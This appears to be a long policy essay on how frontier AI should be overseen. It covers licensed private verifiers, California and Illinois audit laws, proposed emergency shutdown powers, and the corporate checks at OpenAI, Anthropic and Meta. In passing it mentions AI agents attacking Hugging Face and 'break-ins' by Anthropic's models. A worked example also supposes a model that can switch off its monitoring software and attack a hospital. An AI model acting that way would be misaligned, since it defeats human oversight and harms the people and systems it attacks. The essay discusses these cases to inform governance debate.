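| Government | Sets limits, punishes violations, orders a stop | Legal force and a mandate from voters | Detailed knowledge of every model, or a mandate from people abroad | It may be slow, or use its power against critics |
| Auditors | Test models and check companies' claims | Expert judgement of confidential evidence | A mandate to decide how much risk others should bear | They may depend on companies for access and income |
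| Industry | Tests first, helps write technical standards, stops its own models | Inside knowledge and speed | An impartial judgement of its own products | Competition rewards an early release |
| Civil society | Publicises harm, questions officials, brings lawsuits | Criticism from people the others may overlook | Authority to bind the public | Groups may lack money and access, or speak for few people |

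An advantage of dividing the work is that these weaknesses differ, so an event that disrupts one institution may leave the others able to act. An election does not put auditors out of business, for example, and judges keep their posts when a developer's share price falls. But the institutions can still fail together. If developers paid the auditors, funded the campaigners and lobbied the legislators, all three groups would have some reason to please the same few companies.

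### A public-interest layer

A founding member of Meta's Oversight Board has proposed in Just Security a "public interest layer" that neither companies nor governments would control, made up of independent oversight boards, civil society watchdogs, university laboratories and councils of users. The proposal uses Meta's board as an imperfect model. In one case, the board overruled Meta's removal of an anti-scam video that Taiwanese authorities had posted.

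The proposal acknowledges that Meta chose many of the board's first members, pays all its costs and can reject its broader recommendations. An AI oversight board would therefore find its members through open nominations worldwide and draw on an industry-wide fund. It would also issue guidance before harm occurred, which is essential because a cyberattack that kills hospital patients can't be undone the way Meta can restore a wrongly removed video.

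The layer would be "answerable only to the public interest", which would free it from companies and ministers. But Bovens's test of accountability requires an actual forum, and the public interest is not a body that can question or dismiss board members. If the members of a board choose their successors and nobody outside can replace them, the board may hold a developer to account without being accountable itself. A legislature could address this by writing the board's mandate, limiting its members' terms and reviewing its work, but the layer would then get some of its authority from the state.

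### Whether partial legitimacy adds up

Supporters of divided authority sometimes suggest that each institution supplies a part of legitimacy that the others lack. Governments have a mandate from voters, auditors follow careful procedures, developers produce results, and campaigners speak for people whom everyone else has ignored. On this view, the institutions together would have a right to govern AI that none of them has alone.

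Black gives reasons to doubt that the parts of a divided system will work together easily. She sorts claims about a regulator's legitimacy into four kinds: constitutional claims about law and fair procedure, justice claims about the regulator's goals, functional claims about expertise and results, and democratic claims about representation or participation. Different groups make different claims, and satisfying one group can anger another. For example, companies may accept a standards board only if most of its members are technical experts, and campaigners may reject it for that reason. The Forest Stewardship Council tries to manage this conflict by balancing votes among social, environmental and economic chambers.

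ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names, was less successful. It repeatedly changed its membership and procedures to satisfy its critics. According to the political scientist Jonathan Koppell, whose account Black uses, it ended up with little legitimacy in anyone's eyes. Partners can also demand concessions. To get help from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, had to stop publishing blacklists of countries that broke its rules. An AI standards body that needed developers' cooperation might have to give up something just as useful.

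Black studies legitimacy in the sociological sense, so a system that satisfied all these groups might still lack the right to rule. She also observes that replacing a democratic forum with an audit may satisfy people who care about competence but is unlikely to satisfy those who want a say, which matters for the normative question too.

They have good reason to remain unsatisfied. Reviews by other doctors may give a patient better reasons to agree to an operation, but however many there are, they don't replace the patient's agreement. Similarly, auditors may estimate the risk from a model and campaigners may criticise every step of the auditors' work, but this doesn't authorise the developer to expose the public to that risk.

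A divided system also needs someone to decide which institutions belong to it. In Ayres and Braithwaite's basic model, the state or a council of public-interest groups chooses which groups take part. *Tripartism* concedes that this creates a legitimacy problem for the groups left out, and considers two solutions. Joshua Cohen and Joel Rogers suggested that political parties include the choice of groups in their election platforms. Philippe Schmitter proposed giving every citizen vouchers to assign to groups. Groups would receive public money in line with their vouchers, and the state could then favour those with the most. Both solutions give the choice to citizens with an equal say, because the groups cannot authorise themselves.

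Disputes create a further need for public authority. Suppose an auditor concludes that a model fails a safety standard, the developer's experts read the standard differently, and a campaign group thinks both are wrong. Black notes that polycentric systems may have no body to interpret the rules. In AI, an unresolved dispute would usually favour the developer, which has the model and can release it while the others argue. Someone needs the power to keep the model off the market until the dispute is settled. Auditors may also need a law that compels companies to open their records.

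A divided system needs a publicly authorised body to create it, give its members their powers and decide who settles their disputes. Brundage and colleagues come close to accepting this when they say their auditor of auditors would get its legitimacy from government approval. A critic could therefore call the whole arrangement government regulation with some of the work contracted out.

The best reply is that a government can create an institution without controlling it. A parliament can establish a court without gaining the right to decide its cases. It could likewise give auditors a protected right to examine models, give public-interest groups a right to sue, and set a limit on risk that a regulator may not quietly relax. Each institution would then have public authorisation for its own task, so an auditor could certify that a model met the limit but could not raise it. Each could also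 use its powers against the government as well as against a developer.

The publicly authorised body does not have to be a single ruler, either. In a constitutional democracy, legislators write the law, judges interpret it and voters can replace the legislators. Black's *Constitutionalising Regulatory Governance Systems* applies the theory of polycentric regulation to constitutions themselves. A divided system needs a publicly authorised procedure for reaching a final decision, and several bodies may take part in that procedure. The farmers and fishers Ostrom studied had something similar on a small scale. In the systems that lasted, most people who lived under the rules could help change them, and governments generally respected their right to organise.

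This reply preserves a weaker form of the argument from legitimacy. Auditors and campaigners can improve a decision that a legislature has authorised, and can help the public judge whether to renew the authorisation, but they cannot make up for a lack of authorisation. The protection also lasts only as long as the law does. A legislature that dislikes an auditor's findings can abolish the auditor's job, although it would have to do so openly and its members might lose votes at the next election.

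There is no international legislature to pass such a law. International accounting standards offer one way around this. A private board writes them, and governments decide whether to adopt them. The European Union made the standards part of its law. When Black wrote, the EU and the United States were asking in return for a new body to monitor the private organisation's work in the public interest. Governments could adopt private safety tests for AI on similar terms, which would give the tests public authority in each country that adopted them.

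The EU and the United States could make demands of the accounting board because it needed their markets. Black expected the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from rich countries, to resist admitting India and China because the committee did not depend on them. A country that buys few AI services could likewise have little influence over the tests, even if its hospitals were just as exposed to a dangerous model.

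## Private verifiers licensed by the state

A government can license independent private bodies to audit AI developers instead of auditing them itself. This is the most developed design for dividing oversight, and California and Illinois have each passed laws that use part of it. Supporters disagree about whether developers should have to hire a verifier and what a developer should gain by passing.

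### A market for regulation

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies legal and regulatory design, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the theory in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that legislatures lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into rules for AI, and that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to those demands. Under their proposal, the government sets the outcomes, such as a limit on how much help a model may give someone attacking a hospital network, and licenses private regulators to devise the tests and rules needed to achieve them. Every developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.

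Competition between regulators could improve oversight. Suppose one regulator tests models with teams of human hackers, and another builds software that finds the same weaknesses in half the time. Developers move to the second, and the first has to improve or lose its customers. As long as the required outcome stays the same, the public gets equal protection at a lower cost, and private investors pay for research into better tests. The government can also compare several methods in use at the same time, which it can't do when everyone follows one rulebook.

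In an earlier version of the idea (2019), Clark and Hadfield described these markets as global, because one private regulator could hold licences from several governments. A country with few AI specialists could license a regulator that already worked in larger markets. The country would still need enough customers, or enough allies, to make developers care about its licence.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that met "a heightened standard of care". Certified developers would receive protection from tort liability when customers misused their models. If a criminal used a certified model to shut down a hospital, the hospital could sue the criminal but would find it much harder to sue the developer. Consumer protection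 and civil rights law would still apply. The liability protection also seems not to cover an event like the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI's own agents carried it out with no customer involved.

Ball would certify whole companies instead of single models, because developers change their models almost weekly. A certifier would look at a company's research practices and at models the company used only internally, which a licence for each release would miss. He adds that certifiers could pass safety information between competitors, who might break antitrust law if they exchanged it directly.

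The two plans differ on who decides how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield and Clark give that decision to the government. Ball compares his framework to a constitution, which sets out procedures without fixing a goal, and wants private bodies with different technical standards to compete. His plan allows more experimentation when nobody knows which standards work. But unelected certifiers would then help decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the question advocates of participation most want the public to decide.

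### Competition for the easiest verifier

A developer in a hurry may prefer the verifier that finds the fewest faults. Suppose a strict verifier charges $10 million and finds a problem that takes two months to fix, and each month of delay costs the developer $100 million in sales. Hiring the strict verifier would then cost the developer $210 million in total. A lenient verifier that missed the problem could charge twice as much and still leave the developer $190 million better off. With only a few frontier developers to serve, a verifier that lost one of them over a harsh finding would lose a large part of its market, and its competitors would learn to avoid harsh findings.

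Hadfield and Clark rely on the licence to prevent this. The government checks whether each private regulator achieves the required outcomes, and can withdraw its licence if it does not. Requiring developers to buy a regulator's services also helps, because a developer that dislikes every regulator cannot go without one.

This safeguard works best when harm is common enough to count. A government could compare accident rates among self-driving cars approved by different verifiers, but it cannot wait for several catastrophes to find out which AI verifier is lenient. Suppose the models that a lenient verifier approves have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of five years without one is still about 90 per cent (0.98⁵ = 0.904), so a lenient verifier would probably have the same clean record as a good one. The licensing agency would need another measure, such as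 hiding known faults in a test model and counting how many each verifier finds. That requires officials with considerable technical skill, and the shortage of such officials was one reason for using private verifiers.

Government oversight of the certifiers is also Ball's main safeguard against what he calls a "race to the bottom" by regulators and industry. He would protect certified developers from only one kind of liability, which leaves them some reason to be careful. But this protection also gives them a reason to seek whichever certificate is easiest to get, whereas a developer that could lose a lawsuit over any harm has a reason to want a verifier that finds faults early.

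Because developers can opt out, a certifier also cannot demand more than the protection is worth to them. Ball accepts this and describes the system as competing with the status quo. The more developers fear lawsuits over their customers' misuse, the stricter a certifier can be. If courts rarely hold developers responsible for that misuse, few will submit to a demanding inspection.

### California's laws of September 2026

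California's legislature began with a plan much like Ball's. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill, SB 813. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises its successive versions. In an early one, the state's attorney general would have chosen private certifiers for renewable three-year terms and written rules on their conflicts of interest. The certifiers would have had to withdraw approval from models that failed to meet their requirements. If someone sued a developer over an injury or property damage, and the model was certified at the time, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. This protection was weaker than Ball's because the victim could have rebutted the presumption with evidence, but it covered harm from accidents as well as misuse.

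By the summer of 2026 the bill no longer contained the presumption. It instead created a seven-member state commission that would write two levels of standards for AI systems. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. TechNet, a trade association, warned that developers would face conflicting rules because Ohio and Connecticut were considering similar schemes. Both objections appear in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators. The final bill had neither the commission nor its two levels of standards, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

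The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide how an auditor applies to become an independent verification organisation, what qualifies it, and when it should lose that status. Applicants must show their expertise, explain the tests they propose to use, and be free of control by the companies they assess. They may take payment from those companies at market rates, provided that neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. The agency must also convene working groups, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards.

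SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. A developer that does hire one gets very little legal protection. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury may count the audit in the developer's favour and still find that the developer was careless. Failing to meet such a standard does not by itself make a developer liable.

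The law also sets no outcomes for private regulators to achieve, though in Hadfield and Clark's plan, outcomes set by the state give these regulators their public authority. The state approves verifiers, and each verifier proposes its own methods. A hospital that buys a verified model will know that the state considered the verifier competent, but not that the model meets a level of safety chosen by elected representatives.

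The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. Eventually, only registered auditors may sell audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from examining their own work or a company in which they have an interest that could impair their judgement, though an ordinary fee does not count. They may not assign anyone to an audit who, as an employee of the company, had a major role in the audited work during the previous 12 months. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

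The registered auditor gives the company it audited a report, which must list deficiencies, suggest fixes where appropriate, and disclose any important evidence or systems the auditor could not see. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

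The legislature gave the agency until 2028 and 2029 to set this up. On 18 September, Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

| Step | Date in the law | Date after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the rules for becoming an independent verification organisation (SB 813) | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the auditor registry (AB 1405) | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
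| Ban unregistered auditors from selling compliance audits (AB 1405) | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

For 13 months, then, auditors will be able to register but will not have to.

There is a reasonable case for starting with a voluntary system. Business groups that opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent" and wanted auditors to have certified qualifications and professional standards. The legislative committee concluded that the main obstacle to requiring audits was the lack of rules about who could audit, and how. If California had made every developer hire an auditor before deciding who was qualified, it might have produced many worthless certificates. But few firms will invest in becoming verifiers if developers don't have to hire them.

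### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois took the opposite course with SB 315, which requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. These companies must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

The auditor receives the materials it reasonably needs and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. It must explain any serious departures, assess the company's internal controls, and disclose its own conflicts of interest. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the full reports, and that developers must publish summaries. Illinois can therefore learn about a failure that an auditor in California would have to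 report only to its customer.

But a compliance audit checks only whether a developer kept its promises, and the developer writes many of those promises in its own framework. Illinois also tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but businesses say the field does not yet have comprehensive standards, so this rule will be hard to apply. California's criteria for verifiers could help with this, even though California does not require the audits.

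A federal discussion draft from June 2026, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have combined the two approaches. A federal centre would have licensed verifiers and received their results, and large developers would have had to hire a verifier twice a year. The verifier would have judged both whether a developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it.

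### The November 2026 recommendations

Newsom's September order also asked the Government Operations Agency to consider stronger measures, including verifiers based in developers' laboratories. The agency replied with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the governor released on 18 November. It recommends that the state set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing while they train, develop and deploy their models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

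Licensed verifiers would turn the state's standards into tests and assess developers continuously. They would have sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency. The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or lacked expertise.

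This is much closer to the theory of regulatory markets than SB 813, because it restores public standards and compulsory testing. Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised the agency. The others were Alondra Nelson and Jason Goldman, who both once worked in the White House, and the Stanford professor Rob Reich. Hadfield's expertise made her an obvious choice, but because she advised the agency, its support for licensed verifiers is not independent confirmation of her theory.

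The agency went further than her theory by suggesting that the state consider assigning verifiers to developers. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous, who works for the testing organisation METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that they will be invited back. A developer that could not choose its verifier could not look for a lenient one. Experiments in other industries provide evidence on who should choose and pay auditors. But assignment would also end the competition for customers that was supposed to reward better methods. Officials would have to reward good verifiers themselves, perhaps by giving more work to those that found more faults. They could also withhold work from a verifier that contradicted the government,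 which is the danger that private auditing was meant to reduce.

Several recommendations would give the state information that does not depend on verifiers. Developers would have 48 hours, instead of the current 15 days, to report a critical safety incident, and would disclose how much computing power they used to automate AI development. Contractors and former employees would gain whistleblower protection. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

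The agency also recommends an emergency power to shut down a model. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Anthropic's draft federal bill would instead require officials to persuade a judge before blocking a model. California's approach protects the public better during the first hours of an emergency, but a mistaken order would harm the developer until a court acted. To limit that harm, officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift it once the immediate danger had passed.

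None of this is law, so California cannot currently order such a shutdown. The legislature would have to pass a bill to create that power, and lawmakers could introduce one from 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign it, and a federal law might override whatever California passes.

### What happens when a verifier finds a fault

Suppose a verifier tests a new model two weeks before its release and finds that the model can switch off the software that monitors it. The developer thinks this will rarely matter and wants to launch on time.

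Under Ball's opt-in design, the developer has probably hired the verifier to gain protection from lawsuits. The verifier can refuse to certify the company until it fixes the fault. The company can still launch without a certificate if it accepts liability for its customers' misuse of the model. That could be expensive, which gives the verifier some influence. But the company can apply to a competing certifier. If the second certifier approves, the remaining check is the government body that oversees both, and it needs some way to learn what the first found. Nothing in the arrangement itself prevents the launch. If the model later switched off its monitor and attacked a hospital without any customer's involvement, the hospital could still sue, because the protection covers only misuse.

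SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier. A verifier that finds a fault in a model tells the developer, but the law does not require it to tell the state and gives it no power to delay the release. Each verifier sends the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and funding, which need not include its findings about any model. A verifier's contract largely determines whether it may warn the public. SB 813 gives verifiers no right to publish their concerns about a developer, whereas Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 would generally have let evaluators do so, as long as they left out confidential information.

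The developer might itself have to report the fault to the state, since California already requires reports of critical safety incidents. But a fault found during testing may not count as one, because Newsom's order asked whether to widen the definition to cover more cases in which a company loses control of a model. If the developer launches the model and it attacks the hospital, the hospital's lawyers can try to obtain the verifier's report, and a written warning that the company ignored would hurt its case in court. A company that has hired a verifier therefore has a strong reason to fix the fault, but the same risk gives a company worried about lawsuits a reason not to hire one.

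Under the November proposals, the developer could not have avoided the test, and the verifier would send its full findings to the regulator. The regulator could press the developer to repair the monitor before the launch. If the developer refused, officials might argue that a model able to escape monitoring created a serious risk of losing control, and order a halt. They might need to disable only the model's ability to act on other computers, if that removed the danger. The developer could go to court the same day, but the restriction would stay in force unless a judge suspended it. Once the developer fixed the fault, officials would have to lift the order, and the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate what went wrong and update its safety guidance.

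The result would be less certain if the verifier had found a more ordinary fault, such as a weakness that made the model useful for fraud. Such a fault probably would not meet the threshold for an emergency order, so the regulator would have to rely on the penalties for breaking the state's baseline standards. The legislature has not yet written either the standards or the penalties into law.

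## Whether companies' own checks hold when they become costly

Until legislatures write such standards, the public depends largely on checks that developers have built into their own companies. Developers lose little by obeying these checks in ordinary times, so the best evidence of whether the checks hold comes from cases in which obeying them would have meant losing money, staff or a lead over a competitor. There have been enough of these cases since 2023 to judge self-governance partly on its record.

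### OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and when it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it left the nonprofit's directors in control. Their duty was to the nonprofit's mission, investors could not vote them out, and they could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval. In November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in part over safety concerns, according to Fortune (2026). Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board reinstated Altman within days, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats.

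The directors gave way because a developer without its engineers is worth very little, and Microsoft had offered to hire the engineers. No court or regulator had overruled the board. Many employees also had a financial reason to want the old management back, because they owned stakes that they expected to sell soon at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. They may also have trusted Altman more than four directors who would not explain themselves. The episode shows that a legal power to dismiss a chief executive can be useless if the staff will leave with him. It doesn't prove that every such board must fail, since a board that published its evidence might have kept some of the staff on its side.

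Directors whom nobody can remove may defend a company's mission well, but they may also persist with bad decisions. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, whose independent directors Unilever could not easily remove after buying the company. Seven American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion in a dispute over the directors' decisions. One critic called the structure "an ill-considered arrangement".

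In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its for-profit subsidiary, partly to attract investors. It gave up that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states and can go to court to protect charitable assets. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

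The attorneys general set conditions before agreeing not to oppose the change. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A Safety and Security Committee stays within the nonprofit and can order the company to halt a release, even one permitted under the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

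These conditions are stronger than the old arrangement in that OpenAI agreed to them with officials who can enforce them, so it cannot quietly drop them. But they separate powers less, because when the restructuring took effect, every director of the nonprofit except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. The public doesn't know whether the committee has ever stopped a release that management wanted. If it tried, the staff could again threaten to leave, and the attorneys general could not require them to stay.

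### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty is hard to enforce. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and courts give well-informed directors a lot of latitude. A hospital harmed by a model could claim damages, but it could not sue the directors for neglecting the mission.

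Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special share that lets it choose directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The trust has places for five trustees, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes them as insulated from any financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In June 2026, they chose Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, as a trustee.

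Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 added a second group with special voting rights. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of shares, only one of which the public can buy.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9 per cent of general votes in total |
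| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of general votes, including elections for three of the seven directors |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the other four directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote |

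The trust and the founders can together elect every director, whatever the public shareholders want. The trust's share has no expiry date, but the founders' share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace the whole board at once.

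This gives the trust real influence, but only through the people it appoints. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They also cannot dismiss Amodei themselves. They would have to elect directors willing to do it and remove those who refused.

The trustees' majority on the board has also been less secure than it sounds. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four board seats fell vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust on a board of six, and the chief executive normally had the deciding vote in a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat. But for about five months, including the summer when Anthropic had to decide how to respond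 to its own models' break-ins, the directors they had chosen could not outvote management and its allies.

It is harder to find out who can change the trust. Before the listing, the company's charter gave shareholders no power to override the trust, and converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trustees' consent. loops infers that any way of dissolving the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. An earlier analysis, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, concluded from the company's statements that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them.

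If that reading is correct, the trust can protect Anthropic's mission from outside investors but not from the people who run the company. OpenAI's staff overturned a board without any formal right to do so, whereas Anthropic's employees would have one. Founders who wanted to abandon the mission would need their employees' support to overrule the trustees, which could restrain them. It would not restrain them if founders and employees both wanted to release a model and only the trustees objected.

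The founders also influence appointments. Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee, and KSL reports that the company used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee. In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They have experience of regulated industry and government, but neither made his career in AI safety. thezvi makes a similar complaint about the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

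There is no public example of the trust blocking something Anthropic's management wanted. This may mean that management has behaved well or that the trustees prefer to object in private. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can stop important decisions under terms Anthropic has not disclosed. Without seeing those terms, outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees have failed to use a power or never had it.

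### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic also restrained itself through a written policy, publishing the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion. The policy sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous their capabilities were, and required stronger safeguards at each level. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if a model's capabilities outpaced the safeguards. Supporters compared such policies to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, cites a longtime critic who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast".

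Anthropic's policy did not prevent the company from changing it later. It was not a contract with anyone, and under its second version the board could amend it after consulting the trust, even if the trust disagreed.

The board used that freedom in February 2026. The third version dropped the pledge to stop development when safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company instead promised to publish its safety plans and regular risk reports.

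A serious argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops and the others continue, the world may get equally dangerous models from companies that take fewer precautions. thezvi finds the same reasoning in the prospectus, where Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators but treats any slowdown as something for the whole industry. But the new rule requires restraint mainly when a developer has a large lead and would give up little by pausing, not when it is in a close race and may lose its customers. Anthropic also decides for itself how large its lead is.

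By the time of the listing, a long pause had become much more expensive. Anthropic had committed itself to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It would owe much of that money even if the computers stood idle. But it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale was expected to bring in about $79.4 billion more. The total was about three times the payments due in the first year, so Anthropic could afford to stop training for several months. A pause of several years would be harder to afford, because Anthropic made the remaining commitments expecting its business to keep growing.

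On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote in a message reproduced in the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This sounds like the pledge that the company withdrew in February, and it is hard to reconcile with the prospectus, in which Anthropic tells investors that it will not slow down alone. The prospectus is probably the better guide, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, while members of the public who relied on Amodei's message would have no similar claim.

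Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. This makes restraint easier, because shareholders would find it harder to complain if Anthropic did give up profits. The warning and the founders' votes together give Anthropic's leaders unusual freedom to put safety before profit, but they give outsiders almost no way to make the leaders do so.

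### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta went further than either company in one respect by giving outsiders the power to make decisions it must obey. It set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions to remove or leave up content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays for the board through a trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022, and it cannot take the money back. This protects the members from a sudden funding cut after an unwelcome ruling, though the board will eventually need Meta to contribute again.

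The board's ruling on an individual post binds Meta unless obeying would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to publicly but may reject. In 2023, the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

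Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two of the board's members, report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part. This is a respectable figure for advice that a company is free to ignore, but a small correction to a help page counts as much as a change that loses Meta users or political support. Meta may also have left out the most burdensome parts of the recommendations it adopted only in part.

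Meta's largest decisions can fall outside the binding power of its Oversight Board. In January 2025, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside the company's regular procedure, but could not reverse them. It could still overrule Meta on individual posts, applying the rules as Meta had revised them.

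Yoshino and Lemos want AI developers to create bodies that make specific decisions and publish their reasons. Such a body should have funding that the company cannot withdraw, members from around the world, and fixed terms that end early only for good cause. It should also apply standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience, such as the international human rights law that the Oversight Board uses. They find that Anthropic's trust falls short of these criteria because its trustees serve for only a year and it "operates in near-total opacity". Unlike the Oversight Board, however, the trust can change who runs the company.

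Yoshino and Lemos's model would need considerable changes to work for AI. The Oversight Board usually reviews a choice that Meta has already made about a post. An AI board would have to examine a model before release and keep it off the market during the review, and a company would lose much more by giving up that power. Yoshino and Lemos want oversight to come before a catastrophe, but we can infer little from Meta's compliance figures about whether a developer would tolerate months of delay.

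Abiri's more basic objection is that bodies like the Oversight Board improve how a company governs without justifying its authority to govern. Careful judges and published reasons make Meta's decisions less arbitrary, but Meta still wrote most of the rules and defined the board's remit. Human rights law is a partial answer, since governments agreed to it and Meta cannot amend it. It may offer developers guidance against discrimination and unjustified censorship, but it offers much less on how much catastrophic risk to accept, and nobody has authorised such a board to decide that.

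### Promises to governments in 2023 and 2024

Boards and policies at individual companies provide only a few cases, but researchers have also compared many developers using promises the companies made to governments. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as allowing outside testing, reporting their models' limits and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

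*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on eight commitments, using a detailed rubric and awarding points for behaviour the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

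A company that scored zero here may still have guarded its models, since firms have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail and the researchers could count only what they could see. But the companies had made these promises to reassure the public, and a promise that nobody can check provides little reassurance. OpenAI's high score has a similar limit, because the test measures what companies publish, so a company that publishes a lot will do well.

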